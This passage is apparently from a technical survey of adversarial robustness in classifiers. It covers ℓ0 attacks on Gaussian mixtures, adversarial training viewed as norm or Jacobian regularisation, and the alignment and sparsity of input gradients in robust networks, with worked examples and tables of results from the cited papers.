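Some attacks change only a few features but change them as much as they like, such as a sticker on a road sign or a few replaced words in a text. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed features, and the budget is a number k. Against this adversary no linear classifier works even for k = 1, because a large enough change to a single feature with non-zero weight outvotes all the others. (The paper discussed next puts the robust error of a linear rule at one half. Under its own definition, in which the adversary knows the label, the error is 1 unless all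 the weights are zero.)

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) instead propose a non-linear rule. It discards some features, multiplies each of the others by its weight, and sorts the products. It then removes the k largest and k smallest products, including any extreme values planted by the adversary, and classifies by the sign of the sum of the rest. Delgosha et al. prove that, for uncorrelated features, this rule is asymptotically optimal as the number of features d grows.

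Against an ℓ0 adversary, the classifier discards the features with the largest |μᵢ|/sᵢ, which are the most informative, whereas soft-thresholding discards those with the smallest means. The adversary can make only k changes, and it gains most from overwriting informative features. Weak features take fewer changes to make useless, because the adversary only has to replace their values often enough to give them the same distribution in both classes. Making a group of features useless takes a number of changes equal to the sum of their |μᵢ|/sᵢ, up to logarithmic factors. Low variance matters only through this ratio, because rescaling a feature makes no difference to an adversary that can set it to any value.

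Suppose Σ = I and all d features have mean 1/√d, so the standard accuracy is 84.1%. Delgosha and colleagues show that, for large d, an adversary who can change well under √d features has almost no effect, while one who can change well over √d reduces every classifier to chance. With a million features, the transition comes at around a thousand changes, up to logarithmic factors.

The transition is smooth in another of the paper's examples, where the features come in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each block contributes equally to the squared length of μ. If the adversary can change d^α features, the best robust accuracy tends to Φ(√(1 − 2α)) for α up to one half (the paper omits the square root). This accuracy falls from 84.1% to 50% as α grows, because each increase in the budget makes another block useless.

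A follow-up, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), considers only classifiers that use truncated weighted sums, with no separate step for discarding features. With suitable weights, the robust error of these classifiers also approaches the best possible in the Gaussian model. The same truncation can be used in a neural network.

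## Adversarial training as a norm penalty, in linear models and in networks

Adversarial training needs only labelled examples, whereas the formulas for the best robust classifier require μ and Σ. Call y·wᵀx the margin of an example, and let the loss be g(y·wᵀx), where g is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss g(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖∗, so

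max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(y·wᵀ(x+δ)) = g(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖∗)

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is thus ordinary training with a norm of the weights placed inside the loss.

### Inside the loss or outside it

Statisticians more often put the norm outside the loss, minimising the average of g(y·wᵀx) plus a fixed penalty c‖w‖∗. The two objectives are identical for the linear loss g(t) = −t when c = ε. They differ for other losses because, in adversarial training, each example's pressure to shrink the norm is ε times the steepness of g at that example's attacked margin. The steepness of the logistic loss is 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. An example that the classifier still gets right by a wide margin under attack therefore adds little pressure to shrink the norm, whereas a fixed penalty applies the same pressure however well the classifier is doing.

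Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an adversary for whom the norm does become a separate term added to the loss. Support vector machines use the hinge loss max(1 − t, 0), which falls with slope −1 until the margin t reaches 1 and is zero from there on. The sizes of the adversary's perturbations may add up to at most c across the whole training set. Moving an example by a distance a raises its hinge loss by at most a‖w‖∗, so the total can rise by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary achieves this maximum by moving one misclassified example a distance c, since that example's loss is already on the sloping part. The worst-case total is therefore the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗, which is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty.

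The theorem requires data that no linear classifier separates perfectly, because otherwise there might be no misclassified example to attack. It also requires that all the examples share one budget. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, which Xu and colleagues treat as a different problem with overly conservative solutions, since all the examples can be at their worst at once. The two are easy to confuse. Ginodi's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), restates the theorem with the shared budget, but its abstract describes an adversary who moves points within a ball of fixed radius, which sounds like a separate budget for each point.

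Xu and colleagues also use their result to explain why rescaling all features to the same variance often helps a classifier generalise. In their view, rescaling amounts to assuming that disturbances are larger in features that vary more. That may be a good assumption for sensor noise, but Tanay and Griffin's experiment with whitened digits showed that it is a bad one for an adversary whose perturbations are limited by their Euclidean norm in the original units.

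Regression has a similar pair of results. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, lists both ridge regression and the lasso as solutions of worst-case problems, and reports a proof that the lasso's sparsity follows from its robustness. In the versions that give an exact fixed penalty, the adversary again has one budget for the entire data matrix. If each example has its own budget and the loss is the squared residual r², where r = y − wᵀx, the worst case is

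(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

The last term is a fixed penalty, but the middle one grows with the size of the residual. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, credit Ribeiro and others with showing that adversarial training is exactly a data-dependent regularisation for certain problems. The squared loss shows what such a term can look like.

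### Training recovers the robust optimum

On Gaussian classes with unlimited data, it is easy to show where adversarial training ends up. The margin y·wᵀx is normal with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw), so the average loss under attack is

E g(wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗ + sZ), with Z a standard normal variable

Among weight vectors with the same s, the loss falls as wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗ rises, because g is decreasing. The minimiser therefore has the largest wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗ of all vectors with its value of s. Multiplying w by a positive constant multiplies both wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗ and s by that constant, so the minimiser also has the largest ratio (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗)/s of all weight vectors. Robust accuracy is Φ of this ratio, so adversarial training finds the direction of the robust optimal classifier, whatever the norm or the exact shape of the loss. The choice of loss affects only the length of w, which doesn't change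 any predictions. With the exponential loss e^(−t), the length also matches that of the robust optimal classifier, and the trained weights equal Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the adversary's best shift of the class means.

The argument holds only if the loss has a minimum at some non-zero w, as the logistic, hinge and exponential losses all do when ε is below ‖μ‖. The training budget must also equal the test budget, and the weights must have no other penalty. Adding ordinary weight decay, a penalty on ‖w‖₂², to training under a Euclidean budget produces the best classifier for a larger budget than intended.

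Suppose the norm is instead added outside the loss, as a penalty with a fixed coefficient c. Let p be the average steepness of g over the data at the solution, which for the hinge loss is the share of examples with a margin below 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw is proportional to μ − (c/p)u, where u is the worst perturbation of size one against w. The solution of adversarial training satisfies the same condition with ε in place of c/p. So a fixed penalty also produces a robust optimal classifier on this data, but for the budget c/p, which depends on how hard the data are to classify.

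In the running example, with means (1, 0.2) and variances (1, 0.01), we use the exponential loss and a Euclidean norm. A fixed penalty of c = 0.127 then gives the best classifier for a budget of 0.25. If the distance between the classes doubles and nothing else changes, the losses become small, p drops from 0.51 to 0.14, and the same penalty gives the best classifier for a budget of 0.88.

| Class means | Where the norm is | Weight on the precise feature, with the other set to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 |
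|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±(1, 0.2) | either | 1.17 | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| ±(2, 0.4) | outside, c = 0.127 | 0.50 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| ±(2, 0.4) | inside, ε = 0.25 | 7.7 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

On the easier data, the fixed penalty discards most of the precise feature, even though the adversary can no longer cancel it. The resulting classifier is less robust at this budget than the ordinary likelihood rule (98.7%). Choosing c separately for each data set could fix this, but adversarial training makes the adjustment automatically.

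Random noise also gives a ridge, but one that does not depend on the class means. Ginodi replaces each training point with a Gaussian cloud, and the adversary chooses the cloud's shape under a limit σ² on its total variance. With a convex loss, the adversary does the most damage by making the margin vary as much as possible, so it puts all the variance along w. On Gaussian classes this changes the variance of the margin from wᵀΣw to wᵀ(Σ + σ²I)w and leaves its mean unchanged, so the best direction becomes (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, with a ridge of σ². In the running example, the best ridge for a budget of 0.25 is 0.194, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. The noise has to be larger than a worst-case perturbation to have the same effect because it raises the margin as often as it lowers it.

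### Which directions are worth defending

With a finite number of examples, the trained weights contain estimation error, which adversarial training also affects. Tanner and colleagues calculate the resulting errors exactly in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of features d both grow, with n/d fixed. Their simulations with 1,000 features already match the formulas well.

Their inputs all come from one Gaussian centred at zero, rather than from a separate Gaussian for each class. A fixed "teacher" vector θ₀ gives each input x a label y, which is the sign of θ₀ᵀx with some noise. The average of yx is then proportional to Σθ₀. If the teacher gives all directions equal weight, the difference between the class means along a direction is proportional to the variance there. Low-variance directions are therefore fragile in this model but also not very informative, whereas the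 precise feature in the running example is the more informative of the two.

Tanner and colleagues split the adversarial error into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but lie within the adversary's reach of the boundary. They also let the training adversary's reach vary by direction. The norm inside the loss becomes √(wᵀDw), where D is a "defence matrix" with large entries for the directions in which the classifier should be trained against large moves.

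If all directions have the same variance, the errors with and without adversarial training differ by at most a constant times d/n, so adversarial training makes little difference once data are plentiful. This agrees with the two-class model, where the likelihood rule is already the most robust classifier under Euclidean attack when Σ is isotropic.

With two blocks of directions, one of high variance and one of low variance, the choice of defence has a lasting effect. Defending the low-variance block more strongly raises the ordinary error and lowers the boundary error. Which effect is larger depends on the attack. (The proposition that formalises this moves the defence the other way, towards the high-variance block, and as printed has the ordinary error rising and the boundary error falling. Those two signs must be swapped. The same proposition has the total error improving for sufficiently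 weak attacks, and with no attack at all the total is just the ordinary error.)

The defences differ in how much they shrink the weight on each direction. With unlimited data, the same argument as for two classes gives trained weights proportional to (Σ + τD)⁻¹Σθ₀ for some τ. If the defence is proportional to the variance, so that D is a multiple of Σ, every direction shrinks by the same factor and the classifier does not change. This case corresponds to an adversary whose perturbations are measured in Mahalanobis distance. A uniform defence, D = I, multiplies the teacher's weight on a direction with variance s² by s²/(s² + τ). For variances of 5 and 0.2 and τ = 1, it keeps 83% of the weight on the high-variance direction and 17% on the low-variance one. A defence in inverse proportion to variance, scaled to the same total, keeps 98% and 9%.

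Tanner and colleagues tested these three defences on real images, using principal components as the directions. On CIFAR-10 they classified two of the ten classes from the first 2,500 components, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, they separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes with the first 500. They first checked where an undefended linear classifier was vulnerable, by picking out a set of robust components and confining the attack to them or to the rest:

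| Attack on | CIFAR-10 error | Fashion-MNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 22.3% | 4.0% |
| robust components only | 22.3% | 4.3% |
| non-robust components only | 26.5% | 6.0% |
| all components | 26.5% | 6.4% |

Almost all the damage comes through the non-robust components. The cutoff between the two sets was chosen by hand to make this largely true, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks, though it does show that such a split exists.

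They then found that the uniform and inverse defences worked well and the proportional one did worse. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary error was 22.1% with the proportional defence, almost the same as with no defence, as the formula predicts. It was 19.5% with the uniform defence and 19.7% with the inverse one, so defending the low-variance components improved accuracy even on clean images. The unlimited-data theory cannot explain this improvement, because it predicts that robustness either lowers accuracy or leaves it unchanged. These two defences probably helped by reducing overfitting. The undefended classifier had only 7.5% error on its training images, and a norm penalty also suppresses weights that fit noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary error was between 3.9% and 4.0% with all three defences.

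The best training budget also depends on the attack's direction relative to the teacher. When the adversary's strength lies mainly in directions that carry no information about the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error, and the adversarial error falls to the ordinary error. Weight on these directions is only estimation noise, like the weight on the useless third feature added to the running example. When the adversary's strength lies along the teacher vector, suppressing the weight also loses information, so the best training budget is intermediate and has to be found by cross-validation.

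Tanner and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training is equivalent to ridge regularisation. Even when they chose the best ridge penalty for each training budget, the ordinary error still depended on the budget. For small budgets, they expanded g in powers of ε to approximate the adversarial loss by the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one on √(wᵀDw) and one on its square, with coefficients that depend on the margins. Training on this approximation gave similar learning curves but was numerically less stable.

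Some of the boundary error in this model is arguably not a fault of the classifier, because a perturbation can change the correct label, which the teacher sets, as well as the prediction. If we count only attacks that leave the teacher's label unchanged, the error lies between the ordinary and adversarial errors. As the training data grows, the classifier approaches the teacher, and more of the inputs near its boundary are also near the teacher's boundary.

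### A ridge that changes during training

The norm inside the loss also changes how training proceeds. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations that predict the learning curves of stochastic gradient descent when each step uses one fresh example. The general equations cover two Gaussian classes with arbitrary means and with covariances that share their eigenvectors. The most explicit results are for least squares with a single class of zero-mean Gaussian inputs and a target w*ᵀx.

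Let e be the root-mean-square residual. The average size of a Gaussian residual is √(2/π)·e, or about 0.8e, so averaging the worst-case squared loss (with the customary factor ½) gives

½e² + 0.8·ε·e·‖w‖₂ + ½ε²‖w‖₂²

Its gradient is that of ridge regression, with a learning rate multiplied by 1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/e and a ridge of

λ = (ε² + 0.8ε·e/‖w‖₂) / (1 + 0.8ε·‖w‖₂/e)

Both depend on the ratio of the residual to the length of the weights. With ε = 0.25, the ridge is 1.02 when the residual is five times as large as ‖w‖₂, and 0.015 when it is a twentieth as large. The regularisation is therefore strong while the model fits badly and weakens as the fit improves. The random part of the steps differs slightly from that of ridge regression, but Sabelli bounds the effect of the difference by a constant times ε² that does not grow with the dimension.

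If the ratio settles down, as it does in the simulations, training converges to ordinary ridge regression with the final value of λ.

When the targets have no noise and the learning rate is very small, the budget has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the ridge vanishes and training recovers w* exactly. Above the upper one, training drives all the weights to zero. If every variance is 1, the thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25. Low-variance directions reduce the lower threshold. For two directions with equal true weights and variances 1 and 0.01, as in the running example, it is only 0.11.

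Adversarial training with a small budget therefore does not change the solution of this regression problem, while in the two-class Gaussian model even a tiny budget usually changes the best classifier. The regression problem has no noise, so the residual at w* is exactly zero, and the middle term of the loss, which is proportional to e rather than e², has a kink there that keeps the minimum at w*. Two overlapping Gaussian classes always leave some error, so their loss has no such kink.

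Sabelli also compares two ways of choosing the learning rate. Exact line search takes the step that lowers the adversarial loss the most, and the Polyak stepsize takes the one that brings the weights closest to the adversarial optimum. Both are idealised, since they require knowing w*. Their ratio is a product of two factors, one due to anisotropy and one due to a mismatch between ridge parameters. When the average variance is 1, the first factor is

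(v + λ) / (v₂ + λ)

where v₂ is the average squared variance and v is an average of the variances that counts each direction by its share of the remaining error. Suppose half the directions have variance 1.98, the other half have 0.02, and only the low-variance half remains to be learned. With no ridge the factor is 0.01, so line search takes far too cautious a step. With a ridge of 1 it is 0.34. Strong attacks thus reduce the cost of anisotropy for line search, because the ridge makes the directions more alike. For budgets below the lower threshold the ridge disappears near the optimum, and line search becomes as poor a choice as it is in ordinary least squares.

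No constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial optimum, either. The random part of the steps does not vanish there, so the learning rate has to shrink. In ordinary least squares without noise, a constant learning rate can guarantee steady progress, because the steps shrink along with the residual.

### The Jacobian of a network

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near any given input it behaves much like a linear map. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use this to extend the idea of a norm penalty to networks. They consider networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is exactly linear. The input space therefore divides into many regions with a different linear map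 in each. The network f turns an input into a list of scores, one per class, called logits, and within a region

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ

The matrix J(x) is the Jacobian. It is the product of the network's weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units set to zero.

Its largest singular value is the most by which J(x) can stretch an input change of Euclidean length one:

σ(J) = the largest value of ‖Jv‖₂ over all v with ‖v‖₂ = 1

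The v that achieves this is the dominant singular vector. For other norms, the corresponding quantity is an operator norm, which uses one norm for the change in the input and another for the change in the logits. In a linear two-class model with a single score, J = wᵀ, and the operator norm of J is the dual norm ‖w‖∗.

The power method computes the dominant singular vector. It starts with a random v and repeatedly multiplies it by J, rescales the result to length one, multiplies that by Jᵀ, and rescales again. Each round multiplies the component along each singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, the first component grows by a factor of 4 relative to the second in each round, or about 1,000 over five rounds. Multiplying by J takes a forward pass through the network, and multiplying by Jᵀ takes a backward pass.

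Iterated attacks work in nearly the same way. A forward pass computes the logits of the current perturbed input, and the adversary's loss determines a direction u in which to change them. A backward pass computes Jᵀu, the input direction that moves the logits fastest along u. The adversary takes a step that way and projects the result back into the allowed ball. Roth and colleagues prove that this coincides with the power method under three conditions:

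- The whole ball of allowed perturbations lies inside one linear region.
- The step size is infinite, so that after projection each step depends only on the latest gradient.
- The adversary maximises the distance between the clean and the perturbed logits, in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

Adding a multiple of the adversary's loss to the clean training loss is then the same as adding a multiple of the operator norm of J(x), averaged over the training inputs.

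Under the first and third conditions, the two objectives are equal because the largest possible ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖ is ε times the operator norm. By the theorem, the two algorithms also match step by step, which is useful because some of these norms are hard to compute. For an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 distance between logits, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so neither algorithm can be expected to find it every time.

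### What the experiments measured

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard training, with adversarial training, with a penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image, and with an older penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The older penalty limits how much the network can amplify a change to its input anywhere, including in regions that contain no images. The researchers chose penalty strengths that made the penalized networks as accurate on clean images as the adversarially trained one. For adversarial training, they used the smallest perturbation size that let a ten-step attack fool the standard network on almost every image.

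They then computed all the singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer, at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both shrank the singular values considerably, while the weight-matrix penalty had almost no effect. On 2,000 test images, the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training gave practically the same accuracy at every attack strength, and the weight-matrix penalty was hardly better than ordinary training. A much larger network, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, gave the same result on the full test set. Mixing adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty in various proportions made no difference. Clean accuracy was matched in these comparisons, so the Jacobian penalty seems to capture most of what adversarial training did at this budget.

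The attacks also aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors, but this is weaker evidence because multiplying almost any u by Jᵀ favours the directions with large singular values.

The paper uses the alignment to explain why training against single-step attacks, or penalising the gradient of the loss, protects poorly against iterated attacks. Its explanation is that one backward pass is not enough to find the dominant singular vector. However, a step along that vector changes the logits the most, which need not change the label. Suppose a network has two logits, 3x₁ and 3x₁ + x₂. Its dominant singular vector points almost along x₁, which raises both logits equally. The label depends only on their difference, x₂, and a step along the dominant singular vector changes x₂ by about a sixth of the step's length. Inside one linear region, a single backward pass from the difference between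 two logits gives the best direction for swapping those two classes. If single-step attacks are much weaker in practice, a more plausible reason is that the network's gradients change between regions.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The condition on the adversary's loss excludes the usual form of adversarial training, which uses the classification loss. For the cross-entropy loss, the direction u is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. To first order in ε, the worst-case loss is then

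loss(x) + ε‖Jᵀu‖∗

When the network is confident and right, u is close to zero and so is the penalty. In the theorem, the operator norm of the Jacobian is instead added outside the loss and has equal weight on every example. The distinction between a norm inside the loss and one outside it thus carries over from linear models to networks. The experiments suggest that this distinction mattered little on CIFAR-10, where the penalty was tuned to match the clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, too, a well-chosen fixed penalty gives the same classifier. Sabelli's 2026 formula also describes how the penalty's strength changes during training, though only for a linear model.

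The condition on the size of the ball is more serious, because a ball of realistic size spans many linear regions. Roth and colleagues measured how far a network's response departs from the linear prediction as the perturbation grows. For the networks trained adversarially or with the Jacobian penalty, the prediction stayed accurate up to the training budget, even in the adversarial direction. The ordinary network was much less linear, and the largest singular value of its Jacobian rose sharply a short distance from each image. Both training methods also enlarged the linear regions around test images, but not around random points far from any image.

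So the approximation is good for networks that have already become robust, and training itself makes it good. It can still fail in two cases. If the budget at test time is well above the one used in training, nothing keeps the network close to linear that far out. And a penalty computed only from the Jacobian at x can be small for a network that is flat at each training image but steep just beyond it. Such a network is still easy to fool, because an attack that moves through the ball can find the steep part. Roth and colleagues also describe a version of their penalty that compares f(x) with f(x + εv), where v is the dominant singular vector, and so evaluates the network at the full distance. They found this version slightly more stable numerically.

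These experiments support half of the Gaussian account of vulnerability. They show that robust training reduces a norm of the Jacobian at the data, just as it reduces a norm of w. They don't compare the Jacobian's dominant singular vectors with the covariance of the images, so they leave open whether the directions a network amplifies most are also ones in which images hardly vary.

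## Input gradients and the direction between class means

The input gradient of a classifier points in the direction that raises its score fastest. For a linear rule it is the weight vector w, or a positive multiple of w if the score is an increasing function of wᵀx. In the running example, with means ±(1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, the likelihood rule's gradient is 75.8° away from μ. Ilyas and colleagues use this kind of misalignment to explain why the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained classifiers look more meaningful. Their Theorem 3 compares the two kinds of training in the Gaussian model:

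min over μ of cos(μ, ∇fᵣ) > min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f)

Here f is the score of the ordinary likelihood rule, fᵣ is the score after robust maximum likelihood training with an ℓ2 budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The covariance is fixed, and each side uses the class means that give the worst alignment.

### The worst case over all class means

Let κ be the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. For the rule Σ⁻¹μ, the smallest possible cosine is

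2√κ / (1 + κ)

The minimum occurs when the means differ only along the directions of largest and smallest variance, and by the same number of standard deviations in each. The theorem follows because this expression falls as κ grows, and robust training lowers κ by multiplying smaller variances by larger factors. The printed proof uses a lemma about sums of matrices, which is correct despite a slip in the last line of its proof. The strict inequality requires unequal variances, since both sides equal 1 when κ = 1.

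In the running example, κ starts at 100, so the bound is 20/101 = 0.198. When the adversary's multiplier λ is 10, κ falls to 8.7 and the bound rises to 0.608.

| λ | κ | Largest possible angle | Angle for μ = (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 100 | 78.6° | 75.8° |
| 50 | 26 | 67.8° | 67.8° |
| 10 | 8.7 | 52.5° | 48.8° |
| 1 | 2.4 | 24.0° | 14.0° |

The two minima occur at different values of μ, proportional to (1, 0.1) without an adversary and to (1, 0.34) at λ = 10. As stated, the theorem therefore does not show whether robust training improves the alignment for any particular μ.

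### Alignment improves for every class mean

The robust optimal classifier for a Euclidean budget has no such gap. Its weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where the ridge τ grows with the budget. Write mᵢ for the components of μ along the eigenvectors of Σ, sᵢ² for the variances, and

Aₖ = Σᵢ mᵢ² / (sᵢ² + τ)ᵏ

The cosine between the weights and μ is then A₁/(‖μ‖₂√A₂). Differentiating its logarithm with respect to τ gives

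A₃/A₂ − A₂/A₁

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, A₂² is at most A₁A₃, so this is never negative. The angle to μ therefore shrinks as the budget grows, unless μ is an eigenvector of Σ, in which case the angle is already zero.

In the running example, the angle is 75.8° without an attack, 73° at a budget of 0.1, 38.2° at 0.25 and 12° at 0.5.

Robust maximum likelihood also improves the alignment for every μ, which is a stronger result than Theorem 3 states for the same model. The cosine depends only on how unequally the rule weights a unit of class difference in different directions. A stronger adversary brings the learned variances closer together without changing their order, so it can only make these weights more equal.

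Better alignment does not always improve robustness, though. At a budget of 0.25, the most robust classifier is at 38.2° to μ rather than aligned with it.

### An ℓ∞ adversary can turn the gradient away

All of this depends on the Euclidean norm. When Σ = I and μ = (1, 0.5), the likelihood rule has the gradient (1, 0.5), which is perfectly aligned with μ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, soft-thresholding subtracts 0.4 from each coordinate of μ, so the best weights are (0.6, 0.1), 17° away from μ. These weights raise robust accuracy from 72.0% to 72.8%, so the most robust classifier is less aligned with μ than the likelihood rule is.

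The new gradient is also sparser. Hoyer's measure of sparsity is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. It rises from 0.18 to 0.64, and is exactly 1 at budgets from 0.5 to 1.

When the variances differ, an ℓ∞ adversary can turn the gradient toward or away from the direction between the class means. In the running example, the angle between the two falls from 75.8° to zero at a budget of 0.198, then rises to 11.3° at 0.2, where the classifier stops using the precise feature.

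### What people saw in the gradients of robust networks

A deep network's gradient varies from input to input, and photographs of dogs do not scatter around a single average image. Because there is no single difference between class means to compare the gradients with, researchers have compared them with other things, starting with their own impressions.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, with and without adversarial training. For adversarial training, they limited the perturbations to ℓ2 norms of 1.5, 0.314 and 1, respectively, or ℓ∞ norms of 0.3, 4/255 and 0.005, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other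 visible image features.

Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradients much further than in training, to an ℓ2 distance of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, for instance. For robust networks the resulting image often looked like another class, while for ordinary networks it looked like a noisy copy of the original. The proposed reason is that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should come to resemble human vision. They presented pictures rather than measurements and called the experiments only exploratory.

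An earlier paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reported a similar result with a different ranking, also based on comparing gradients by eye. Networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient had the most interpretable gradients, while those of adversarially trained networks were only slightly more interpretable than those of ordinary networks.

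### Alignment with the input

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced impressions with a number. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's score at x, the alignment is

α(x) = |xᵀg| / ‖g‖₂

For a linear two-class rule without an offset, this is exactly the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. In the running example, the best classifier at a budget of 0.25 raises this distance at a class mean from 0.25 to 0.80.

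The identity fails for networks for two reasons. Biases add a constant to the score, as an offset does in a linear rule. With many classes, the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between two scores, but α uses only one.

Etmann and colleagues produced networks of differing robustness by varying the strength of a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet, then attacked 1,000 validation images per network. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment levelled off at the highest robustness levels.

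Among individual MNIST images, those that were harder to attack also had better-aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation within a network. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each network is from linear. So the relation is exact for linear rules but holds only on average for a large network.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, explain why a flexible network's gradients might align with each input separately. In the linear approximation near x, the boundary between two classes lies at distance (gᵀx + b)/‖g‖₂ from x, where g is the difference between the classes' gradients and b the difference between their offsets. If b is at most a fixed multiple of ‖g‖₂, this distance is largest when g points along x. Walker and colleagues prove that the most locally robust classifier has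 this alignment at every training example if the network can fit each example independently. On CIFAR-10, robustly trained networks with more capacity aligned more closely with their training images. On MNIST, alignment fell as data augmentation increased.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it cannot align its gradient with each individual example. It maximizes the average distance when its gradient points along the average of yx, which is μ. The Gaussian result is therefore consistent with the result about individual examples. However, the Gaussian result predicts that the gradient is the difference between the class means, while the other predicts a copy of the picture, including any background.

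*DeepDefense* (2025) reverses the argument by training networks to align the loss gradient with the input. If the alignment is perfect, small perturbations perpendicular to the input have no first-order effect on the loss. The Gaussian model gives a reason for caution, because in the suppressor example, where the low-variance direction is robust, a classifier that points along μ is much less robust than the likelihood rule.

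### Sparse gradients under ℓ∞ training

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied sparsity instead of alignment. Their theorem covers one step of ℓ∞ adversarial training in a single-layer model, for a feature that has a positive weight, is independent of the others given the label, and has mean a > 0 in class +1 and −a in class −1. The expected change in the weight is at most a positive factor times (a − ε), so the weight shrinks on average if the budget ε exceeds a. This threshold is the same as in the Gaussian solution, but the theorem doesn't assume Gaussian data.

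They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when a few are much larger than the rest. They applied it to integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to x and multiplies the average by the change in each feature. The table gives the increase in the Gini index over ordinary training and, in brackets, the accuracy lost on clean data.

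| Dataset and model | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, network | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushroom, linear | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase, linear | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

In the linear models, adversarial training and the ℓ1 penalty produce similar sparsity, as expected if adversarial training amounts to an ℓ1 penalty. In the networks, the ℓ1 penalty produces much less sparsity than adversarial training. A likely reason is that the ℓ1 penalty applies to the weights of every layer, while adversarial training penalises the input gradient, which is the same as the weights only in a linear model.

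*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer, for a close variant of adversarial training with weight decay. The number of examples and hidden units grows while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. In this limit, among the classifiers with the lowest ordinary loss, training selects one that minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is ℓ1, which favours sparse gradients.

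The selection matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, the usual cross-entropy loss produces no ties, because it is strictly convex and the data have positive density everywhere. The theorem therefore does not explain the sparsity of networks trained with cross-entropy at a fixed budget, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

Lunk and colleagues ran these experiments on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and on ImageNet with a 50-layer one. ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser, even with budgets small enough to leave clean accuracy roughly unchanged. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor weight decay increased it. The Gaussian model shows the same difference, because soft-thresholding sets weights to zero and a ridge does not.

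### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a different explanation. They assume that images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pictures. Any small change to an image can then be split into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. A network is off-manifold robust if the second part affects its output much less than the first. They prove that, for very small random noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying almost entirely along the surface. Such a gradient resembles a change from one plausible picture to another, which would explain why it looks meaningful.

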